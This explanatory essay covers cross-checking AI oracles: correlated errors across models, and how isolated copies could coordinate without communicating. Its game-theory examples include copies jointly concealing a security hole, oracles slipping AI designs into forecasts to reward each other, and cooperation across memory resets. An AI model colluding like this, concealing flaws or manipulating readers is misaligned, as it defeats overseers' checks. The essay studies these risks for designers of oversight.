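### Some inputs are harder for everyone

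Engineers studied this problem in safety-critical software decades ago. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that copying a program also copies its design faults. In *N-version programming*, several teams instead write separate programs to the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes, and a voting mechanism compares the outputs.

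Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even teams that never communicate shouldn't expect their programs to fail independently. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

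chance that both fail = average of *θ*² = *p*² + variance of *θ*,

where *p* is the average of *θ*, or the chance that one program fails on a random input. The last step is the definition of variance, the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Variance is never negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They match the prediction only if every input is equally difficult.

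Suppose every program fails on the same 1% of inputs and works on the rest. The average failure rate *p* is 0.01, *p*² is 0.0001, and the variance of the failure rate across inputs is 0.0099. The chance of joint failure is 1%, compared with 0.01% for two programs that fail independently, and adding more programs doesn't lower it. In a milder case, half of the programs fail on 2% of inputs and none fail on the rest. Each program is still wrong 1% of the time on average, but two fail together on 0.5% of inputs, fifty times as often as if they failed independently.

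Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how correlated failures affect majority voting. In one of their examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and the engineers want the vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen with the spread of difficulty they assumed across inputs. On any input that more than half of the possible programs get wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

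This is a particular problem for oracles, because people consult them about questions they find hard. If those questions are also hard for most AI systems, a low error rate on easier test questions is little help in predicting how often several oracles will be wrong together.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested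 reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. They actually did so 1,255 times, and eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. Programs from the two universities often failed together, so local teaching doesn't explain the result.

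Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders, giving an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

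Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing. They said that their own, more rigorous method had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs that one of the critics had worked on. It used a method close to the one the critics recommended and came to the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's experiment.

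In Knight and Leveson's experiment, developing programs separately helped a good deal on average, though far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The average program failed about 70 times in 100,000 tests, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed about four times in 100,000. But as Littlewood and colleagues note, some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

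### Correlated errors in language models

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

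More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The similarity score compares how much two models agree with how much they would agree if they had the same accuracies but their mistakes were unrelated. Models with unrelated mistakes score 0. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model only with models from other developers in its band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

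In one study, nine models graded the answers of 39 others. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model only 67%.

Part of this correlation may come from the tests themselves. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists errors in the answer key among the possible causes of shared mistakes. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error, and this will happen more often with good models than with bad ones.

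Studies from 2026 show what correlation does to larger groups. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independence predicts less than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

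where *r* is the average correlation. For these nine judges it gives 2.18. If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes.

Voting can even do worse than relying on one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were right were often outvoted.

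*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, measures how often all the models get the same question wrong. On open-ended problems in mathematics, code and science, estimates of this rate based on correlations between pairs of models were 2.5 to 8.3 times too low. When models answered the same science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one was nearly always right. Open-ended questions still have an advantage for a cross-check, because models that all fail may give different wrong answers, which alerts the operators to a problem.

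### What asking the same model again can catch

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so operators can put one question to many copies of a model and see whether the answers vary. *Semantic entropy* is a measure of this variation. A program collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose the company asks ten copies which of its 200 routines contains a hole. If all ten name routine 88, the entropy is 0. If they name ten different routines, it is about 2.3, and the company can tell that the model is guessing.

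The method works well on such unstable answers, but a model with a stable false belief gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all mean the same as the model's standard answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five answers per question. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy than right ones, but the AUROC was only 0.58, little better than guessing.

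In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, 50 for each combination of question and set-up. In one comparison, answers were highly consistent in 77% of the science cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller check on three Claude models also found confident errors, and models from different providers shared them more often than chance would predict.

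*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* separates the random scatter in 15 small models' numerical estimates from the error that remains after averaging. Each model's repeated estimates scattered almost independently around its own average for the question, so taking the mean of many estimates removes most of the scatter. The averages were still wrong, and the errors of two models' averages had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme cases. Asking one model thirty times therefore gives a precise estimate of its usual answer, including its error, and a second model often makes a similar error.

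Changing a question slightly can expose some faults that repeating it unchanged misses. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs from Knight and Leveson's study received a slightly different input after failing. Depending on the fault, the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%.

Operators can also ask about the opposite claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out that a model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and operators can detect the error without knowing which claim is false. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted. It can't expose a false claim if both models also reject the true opposite, because their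 answers are then consistent.

### Which differences reduce shared error

In conventional software, managers can force programs to differ, for instance by giving each team a different programming language and testing method. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula then becomes the covariance between an input's difficulty under one method and its difficulty under the other. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues report a negative covariance from an experiment with planted errors, though they call the experiment rather contrived. The covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data.

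Language models from different developers or with different architectures share slightly fewer mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimated that when two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added 13.5. Goel and colleagues found that even Mamba, a design quite unlike the usual transformer, may not make a model's mistakes different enough.

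Training matters too, but its effect is harder to measure. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of the training data, so the operators of an oracle can't learn from these studies how much they would gain by training a variant on different text.

Choosing models for their overall diversity has shown little clear benefit. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 most diverse groups of five models with equally capable groups. Models in the diverse groups gave the same wrong answer less often, by 0.014 on one chance-corrected scale and 0.040 on another, but both differences could have been due to chance.

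Gorbett and colleagues show why a real drop in correlation can have so little effect. They measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation *ρ*, this happens with probability

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

which is Eckhardt and Lee's formula with the variance written as a correlation. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 while joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because two of the families contributed a single, less accurate model each.

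Improving accuracy can reduce shared mistakes more than increasing diversity does. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. Even if the more accurate models had a correlation of 0.5, the overlap would be only 5.5%.

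## How copies can act together without communicating

Two isolated oracles may share blind spots, and they may also both find a security hole and separately decide to hide it. If they are copies, each can predict the other's choice from its own inclinations. Keeping them apart or wiping their memories doesn't prevent this, because they don't need to exchange messages. This is a form of acausal coordination, in which parties act together without causal contact because each one's reasoning is evidence about the other's or logically tied to it.

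### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose the company has two copies of its oracle check the same routine, and both find a hole. If both report it, each gets a reward of 1. If both stay silent, the company installs the routine, thinks well of both and gives each of them 2. To encourage honesty, the company gives 3 to an oracle that reports a hole the other concealed, and the other gets nothing. Each oracle's own reward is therefore:

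| | Other stays silent | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 2 | 0 |
| Reports | 3 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each oracle gains a point by reporting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both report. Game theorists call silence "cooperation" and reporting "defection", even though the company wants its oracles to report, because the words describe how the players treat each other.

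An oracle that follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best effects. Its answer does not affect its copy's answer, so it takes the copy's answer as given and reports the hole. Two such oracles get 1 each.

An oracle that follows evidential decision theory chooses the act with the highest expected reward, given that it has performed that act, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). If it learned that it had stayed silent, it could infer that its copy had too, for a reward of 2. If it learned that it had reported, it could expect only 1, so it stays silent.

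Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, leads to silence for a different reason. The oracle treats itself and its copy as two places where one decision procedure runs. It compares the outcome if that procedure outputs "silent" in both places with the outcome if it outputs "report" in both, and again gets 2 against 1. The evidential and functional theories can disagree when two systems' choices are correlated but don't come from the same calculation, because an evidential oracle may count that correlation and a functional one does not.

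The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the same conclusion in the 1980s and called this way of thinking superrationality. His argument doesn't require exact copies. If all the players face the same situation and reason equally well, then when one finds an argument convincing, the others should too. They will all choose alike, so each should make the choice that gives the best outcome when everyone makes it.

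Two copies of a language model may give different answers by chance, but this doesn't remove the incentive. If both copies stay silent with probability *s*, each gets an average of

2*s*² + 3*s*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)² = 1 + *s*,

which is highest when both always stay silent.

### What the argument against isolation assumes

The argument that isolated oracles can still work together against their operators has five premises:

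1. Each oracle knows or guesses that others like it exist.
2. Their choices are linked.
3. Each decides in a way that takes the link into account.
4. Each gains if they all depart from honest answers together.
5. They can settle on the same departure.

Operators can avoid telling an oracle about the other copies, but it may guess that they exist, and it can act on that guess without being sure. Suppose an evidential oracle thinks there is a chance *e* that its partner is a copy, and expects any other partner to report the hole. Silence is then worth 2*e* points on average and reporting is worth 1, so the oracle stays silent if *e* is above one half. If each oracle got 18 more points whenever the other stayed silent, the threshold would fall to 5%.

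Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons why the choices of several AIs may be linked. The AIs may run on the same base model, or they may have separately arrived at similar solutions to the same task. Operators can weaken the link by using variants, but how weak it must be to prevent coordination depends on what the oracles stand to gain.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) describes the link with a number *b*, the chance that if one player changed its strategy, the other would make the same change. It uses the same rewards as the table above. If both oracles report, switching to silence is worth 2*b*, against 1 for continuing to report. If both are silent, switching to reporting is worth *b* + 3(1 − *b*), against 2 for staying silent. In both cases, silence is better when *b* is above one half. If each player gets three more points whenever the other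 stays silent, *b* only has to be above 0.2. Differences between oracles therefore give less protection when the reward for staying silent together is large.

It is also hard to say when two different programs are linked in the way functional decision theory requires. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending the theory, acknowledges that a full version will need accounts of algorithmic similarity and of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed calculation had a different result. Critics ask, for example, whether a calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer runs the same algorithm as an ordinary one. One reply is that an agent doesn't need a general answer. It can look for a reliable match between its choices and the other system's on the point that matters, for instance by trying many inputs, and reason causally if it finds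 none. An isolated oracle can't run such tests on the others, although it may know how they were built.

**Taking the link into account.** Some philosophers deny that a rational agent would take the link into account. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* attacks the theory with a case in which an agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 to take. A very reliable predictor has left a note saying that it expected the agent to take that box and so put a bomb in the other. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the box with the bomb and burns to death. It reasons that if its procedure chose that box, the predictor would have foreseen this and left the bomb out. Defenders of the theory, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz summarises them, judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. An agent with this policy saves $100 in nearly every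 case and dies only when the predictor is wrong.

Operators need to know how their oracle makes decisions, but not which decision theory is right. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning can arise without anyone programming it. An agent that learns to predict its own actions along with everything else will learn that similar agents behave similarly, and treat its own choice as evidence about theirs.

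Many language models do account for the link between their own choice and a similar player's when someone points it out. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own and instructed them to maximise their own points. Six defected at 0% similarity and cooperated fully at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. Cooperation was much harder for the models with more than two players, which is mildly encouraging for operators who compare many oracles.

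Some models were too ready to believe in a link. When Kundu and colleagues said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that it was noise. An oracle might therefore lie because it wrongly expected the others to tell the same lie. Its answer would then not match theirs, and the cross-check would catch the lie.

Training can also make a model reason more causally. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes how researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against itself. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Two cooperators scored 1 each and two defectors scored 0. When only one side defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator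 scored −1. If eight of the 16 answers cooperate, those eight average about −0.07 and the defectors about 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though every answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. The researchers also used DTBench, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as a test of reasoning about decisions that are informative about similar agents, such as copies. On its 130 questions about attitudes, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from the evidential view to the causal one, and two moved the other way. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers had not trained in this way, each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 answers. The experiment was deliberately simple, so the effect of ordinary training could be much weaker.

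**Gaining from a joint lie.** If an oracle cares only about the score for its own answer, and the company can check that answer, a shared lie gains it nothing. The oracles in the table above gain only because the company rewards silence by mistake. An oracle with a goal in the outside world has a more direct motive to lie. If two copies both want the hole to stay open, neither wants to expose the other, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. Even causal reasoners will then cooperate if each expects the other to.

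**Settling on the same plan.** Exact copies that receive the same question can easily choose the same lie, unless they pick it at random. It is harder for them to take different roles. In one of Hofstadter's games, twenty people who can't communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, and the prize is paid only if exactly one asks. If they all reason alike, their best strategy is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty, and exactly one person then asks only 38% of the time. Oracles with different questions can avoid this problem, because each one's question determines its role. In the pumping-station example, question 2 gave one run the job of writing the routine that sends messages.

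### Two oracles that reward each other

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this kind of reasoning could defeat his counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when its answer is erased unread. A single oracle of this kind has no reason to manipulate its readers, but two can help each other.

Suppose that oracle B's answer is erased and oracle A's is not. A's forecast contains the design of a powerful AI, perhaps hidden in the last few digits, and leads the people who read it to build that AI. The AI then takes control of whatever B was asked to predict and makes B's answer exactly right. B's message contains a similar design that would reward A if the roles were reversed. Each oracle helps the other when its own answer is read, which is a situation it doesn't care about, in return for help when its own answer is erased, which it does care about.

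Suppose two oracles' answers each have an independent 1% chance of being erased. An oracle is rewarded only if its own answer is erased, so it can compare its options by assuming that its answer was erased. Suppose an honest answer then earns a reward of 0.8, while a manipulative answer earns 1 if people read a manipulative answer from the other oracle, and 0 otherwise.

| | Other is honest | Other is manipulative |
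|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Manipulative | 0 | 0.99 |

The last figure is 0.99 because there is a 1% chance that the other oracle's answer was erased too.

Each oracle does best by matching the other's choice, so unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither honesty nor manipulation is best whatever the other does. An oracle that takes the other's answer as given should be manipulative only if it thinks the other is more than about 81% likely to be manipulative. Two superrational oracles choose manipulation without first needing that expectation, because each compares 0.8 for joint honesty with 0.99 for joint manipulation.

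The plan has practical obstacles. A six-digit forecast carries only about 20 bits, far too few to hold the design of an AI. That AI would also have to take control before the judge scores the forecasts. One commenter suggested that a persuasive argument might work instead of a design. An oracle asked about tomorrow's weather could try to persuade people to reward every oracle that made the same argument.

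Operators could also erase either all of their oracles' answers or none of them. No oracle would then be rewarded when people had read another's message. But this works only if each oracle is sure of the arrangement. An oracle that suspects another laboratory has an oracle too could design an AI that searches for such oracles and rewards those that would have done the same for it.

### Why one causal reasoner is not enough

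Developers might try to make their oracle follow causal decision theory. Armstrong accepts that two oracles that follow it won't make this trade. With the numbers above, that holds as long as each expects the other to be honest, since neither gains by switching alone. But developers control only their own oracle, and other people may design theirs differently or guard them less carefully.

Suppose that A reasons causally, B follows functional decision theory, and each knows the other's code. B adopts a policy of giving the manipulative answer whatever A does. A works this out from B's code and takes it as fixed. Honesty would then give A 0.8 and manipulation 0.99, so A chooses manipulation. B also gets 0.99, instead of the 0.8 it would have got if both were honest. B doesn't have to commit before A decides, as long as A can predict what B will do.

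Armstrong compares B's policy with extortion but thinks it is closer to a trade, because both oracles gain. A has no incentive to refuse, because by the time it decides, refusing would only lower its reward. Making A a functional reasoner wouldn't prevent the trade, since both oracles would then be willing to make it.

### An oracle that refuses every deal

Armstrong's proposed solution is an "anti-FDT" agent, which combines functional and causal reasoning so that it rejects all such trades. It decides in two steps:

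1. It takes some harmless default answer, such as a blank message, and works out what the world would be like if its decision procedure gave that answer. It assumes that any copy or simulation of itself gives the default too, and that any oracle able to predict it responds to the default.
2. It then holds this picture of the world fixed and chooses the answer with the best effects, as a causal reasoner would.

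If A is an agent of this kind, it first assumes that its own message is blank. On that assumption, B gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because there will be no manipulative message from A to reward it, so B should be honest. A then takes B's honesty as fixed, compares 0.8 for an honest answer with 0 for a manipulative one, and is honest too.

Armstrong describes several weaknesses. B has an incentive to look as if it would be manipulative even when replying to a blank message. If A believes this, it will go along, just as a causal reasoner would. A therefore has to work out whether B is bluffing, and whether some earlier AI built B to be stubborn for this purpose.

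A may also model the world incorrectly, because the other oracles may be responding to its actual behavior instead of its default. When two anti-FDT agents need to make matching choices, they repeat their default, even if another choice would be better for both. An agent that reasons this way misses rewards that others collect, so it has a reason to build successors that reason differently. Developers would have to make sure that neither the oracle nor further training removed the safeguard.

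The design also fails if the oracle is unsure which oracle it is. Even a causal reasoner may then look for the policy that would be best for all the systems it might be. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with two selfish players, Alice and Bob. Both get 1 if they cooperate and −1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −1. If there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their choices, Alice may be paid as if she had done what Bob did, and vice versa. When one defects and the other cooperates, each then gets 0.5 on average. This makes cooperating better for Alice whatever Bob does, because she gets 1 instead of 0.5 if he cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects.

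Armstrong's remedy is to tell the oracle that it is the one in this box, at this time, answering this question, and to have it act as if that were true even if it isn't. A commenter asked what makes "this box" special, since a distant superintelligence could simulate an oracle with the same input. Developers could build an oracle that assigns no probability to such simulations, but adding an instruction to the question wouldn't be enough, because the simulated oracle might receive the same instruction.

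This remedy conflicts with using resets to hide tests, which works only if the oracle can't tell which run it is in.

### Short answers in sequence

Low-bandwidth oracles, which give people only very short answers to read, may cooperate even if they all reason causally. Suppose ten of them answer in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. One sequence of ten answers would lead to an AI that gives every oracle the maximum reward of 1. An oracle gets 0.8 for an honest answer and 0 for contributing to a sequence that fails.

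If the first nine oracles have supplied their parts, the tenth gains by completing the sequence. The ninth can foresee this, so it supplies its part too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The plan requires a lot of confidence. If the first oracle thinks that each of the other nine has a 98% chance of playing its part, the plan is worth 0.83 to it, so it begins. At 97%, the plan is worth only 0.76, so the oracle answers honestly.

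This cooperation is causal, because each answer affects the next oracle's choice. Counterfactual oracles avoid it because they are rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. The AI appears only if people read the messages, and in that case the oracles gain nothing.

Armstrong concludes that low-bandwidth oracles with causal reasoning are safe if they all answer at the same time, but that functional reasoners would still be dangerous. Operators who have to consult the oracles in turn can settle each one's reward before asking the next, as Armstrong and O'Rourke recommended, so that a later AI can't reward the earlier oracles. If rewards can't be settled for months, operators can agree on a date that no oracle's episode may include. Oracles whose episodes end before that date are then safe from this kind of plan, unless a dangerous AI has already appeared for some other reason.

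### Forecasters that learn from each other

Commenters on these designs also described predictors that become manipulative without deciding to cooperate. In one case, an oracle forecasts share prices and a second forecasts crop yields. Each simulates a world in which its own answer is missing and reports the result.

The crop oracle's simulated world still contains the share-price oracle. Suppose the share-price forecasts spell out the code of an AI, which people in the simulation run. The AI takes over farming and arranges the harvest so that the yields also spell out its code, and the crop oracle reports those yields. The same happens in the share-price oracle's simulation, with the roles reversed. Each forecast is correct given the other, and together they bring the AI into existence. A short-sighted objective or causal reasoning wouldn't prevent this, because neither oracle chose its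 answer for a reward.

But two ordinary forecasts would be just as consistent with each other, and the example doesn't explain why the simulations would arrive at the dangerous pair. As a remedy, the commenter suggests that each oracle imagine a world in which every calculation like its own returns a blank. That would remove the other oracle's forecast from the simulation, but it again requires a way to tell which calculations are alike.

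In a more ordinary case, several groups each train a counterfactual oracle to forecast the same market. Each oracle learns only when its own forecast is erased, but people can usually still read the other oracles' forecasts. It therefore learns about a world that those forecasts have influenced.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional company, which makes a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast and otherwise 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast, shows how large this effect could be. A single counterfactual oracle predicts 6. Now suppose there are two, with independent 1% erasures, and people rely on whichever forecast they can read. When one oracle's forecast *f* is erased, the other's is still visible 99% of the time, so both settle where

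*f* = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6*f*) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives about 10.4. A forecast designed to fulfil itself would be 10.5, so the second oracle has undone nearly all the benefit of the erasures. The groups could prevent this by using the same random numbers, so that all their forecasts are erased together.

### Cooperation across resets

The argument about parallel copies also applies to one oracle that operators reset after every answer. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. A short-sighted agent should press it, because the later loss isn't its own.

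But the agent may consider that its predecessor faced the same button and reasoned the same way. If the agent presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which gives the agent a total of 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and the agent's total is 0. Refraining is better by 9 points, even for an agent that cares only about the present episode.

The first agent in the series has no predecessor, so it loses a point by refraining. But a reset oracle can't remember whether it is the first. If it thinks it had a predecessor with probability *q*, it gains an average of 10*q* − 1 points by refraining, so it should refrain whenever *q* is above 10%. Wiping its memory therefore makes even the first agent more likely to cooperate.

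An oracle that is rewarded separately for each answer might do the next run a favour by giving a slightly worse answer that makes the company's graders more lenient. Each run loses a little by doing this but gains more from what the previous run did, so separate rewards don't remove the incentive.

A causal reasoner would press the button, because nothing it does now can change what its predecessor did. An evidential reasoner would also press it if it could already see what its predecessor did, for example in an old answer the operators had pasted into the question. Its own choice would then give it no new evidence about its predecessor. A functional reasoner might still refrain, because the same procedure responded to the same kind of evidence in the earlier run.

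Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect on causal reasoners. Suppose pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every agent that is past the thousandth step. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that step should refrain for its own sake.

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. An agent following it would always defect against its copies, break any acausal deal, never doubt which agent it was, and never turn itself into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory fails the last requirement, because a causal agent that expects to face such problems can gain by changing how it decides. One commenter thought that making sure an AI had this theory would be about as hard as aligning it.

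Another commenter was more optimistic, because common training methods reinforce individual actions and so favour defection in games like these. Selection among whole systems could instead favour cooperation, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training. The pressure towards defection also ends when developers stop updating the oracle, because training no longer corrects a run that gives up some reward to help the others.

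## The dispute over whether collusion can be prevented

Copies that reason alike could cooperate without exchanging a message, but designers may still be able to stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts they can, because he expects sufficiently capable systems to find a way to work together against people. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks ordinary training pushes against collusion. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can make collusion fail by choosing systems that differ and limiting what they know about each other.

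The written argument goes back to Yudkowsky's remark that people who can't reach a goal safely with one AI shouldn't imagine doing it safely with two. Christiano answered in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). He defends building a system from parts trained for different objectives, as developers already do with the vision, control and route planning of a self-driving car. He considers collusion between the parts the most principled objection, and he explains the reasoning behind that objection before replying to it.

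### The cookie game

Each day, two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent interferes, the theft fails, the thief loses 2 and the agent that interfered gains 1. When both try to steal, each agent's payoff is:

| | Other lets you steal | Other stops you |
|---|---|---|
| You let the other steal | 1 | −2 |
| You stop the other | 2 | −1 |

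An agent always gains a point by stopping the other, so each should expect the other to interfere, and neither should try to steal the cookie. The hope behind a cross-check is that the same reasoning applies when the cookie is a hidden security hole and the interference is an honest report.

Christiano shows that the agents can easily collude if they can make binding commitments. Each can promise to interfere only if the other does, and both then steal every day.

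If designers rule out commitments, repetition can take their place. Suppose the agents let each other steal until one interferes, after which neither steals again. Interfering earns 2 today and nothing later. With a discount factor of *γ* per day, carrying on is worth

1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*),

which is at least 2 whenever *γ* is one half or more. Agents that give even moderate weight to tomorrow can therefore keep stealing.

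Designers could try to prevent collusion by letting the agents meet only once. But if the agents can see each other's reasoning, one may commit itself by rewriting its own policy or adopting a false belief. Even a slight view of each other could let them pass messages. With no view at all, they might still coordinate by knowing how the other thinks, depending on how designers optimised them. Christiano isn't sure his list of loopholes is complete.

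A pessimist would say that closing loopholes one at a time relies on the hope that the AI can't get around the safeguards. On this view, designers who optimise one part of a system for X and another for Y should expect the whole to pursue some mixture of X and Y, and shouldn't count on a third result that depends on the parts remaining rivals.

### What gradient descent rewards

Christiano's reply is that agents in the cookie game collude because they choose whole policies with an eye to how the other will respond. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, makes a narrower comparison:

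1. The rest of the system produces an input *B*, such as an attempted theft.
2. Training considers small changes to the learner *f* and works out the loss *ℓ*, or penalty, that each changed version would have received on the same input.
3. It adopts the version with the lowest loss, after adding a charge for moving far from *f*.
4. The process repeats with a new input.

In step 2, *B* stays the same. Stopping the theft would have scored better, so training makes the learner more likely to stop thefts. This comparison doesn't include the possibility that the other agent will retaliate tomorrow.

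A theorem makes the point precise if the loss is convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips where training could get stuck. After *T* rounds, for any fixed alternative *f*′,

Σ *ℓ*(*fᵢ*(*Bᵢ*), *Bᵢ*) ≤ Σ *ℓ*(*f*′(*Bᵢ*), *Bᵢ*) + regret,

where the regret grows more slowly than *T*. One alternative is to stop every theft, which would have gained a point for each theft that the learner let pass. If the regret grew like the square root of *T*, the learner could let only about 1,000 thefts pass in a million rounds.

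The theorem concerns external regret. As *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) explains, external regret compares a learner with the best fixed policy, assuming the opponent would have acted the same way regardless. *Policy regret* also accounts for how the opponent would have responded. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can cooperate indefinitely if both play tit-for-tat, which means repeating the other player's last move. But in the example in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026), each earns 0.4 points a round less than it would by always defecting, if the opponent's moves are held fixed. Training that guarantees low external regret therefore can't converge on this kind of cooperation.

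Designers would lose some of this protection if they trained for low policy regret, the more natural standard against opponents that adapt. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, 2018) shows that between self-interested players, play with no external regret also has no policy regret, but the policy standard allows outcomes that the external one excludes.

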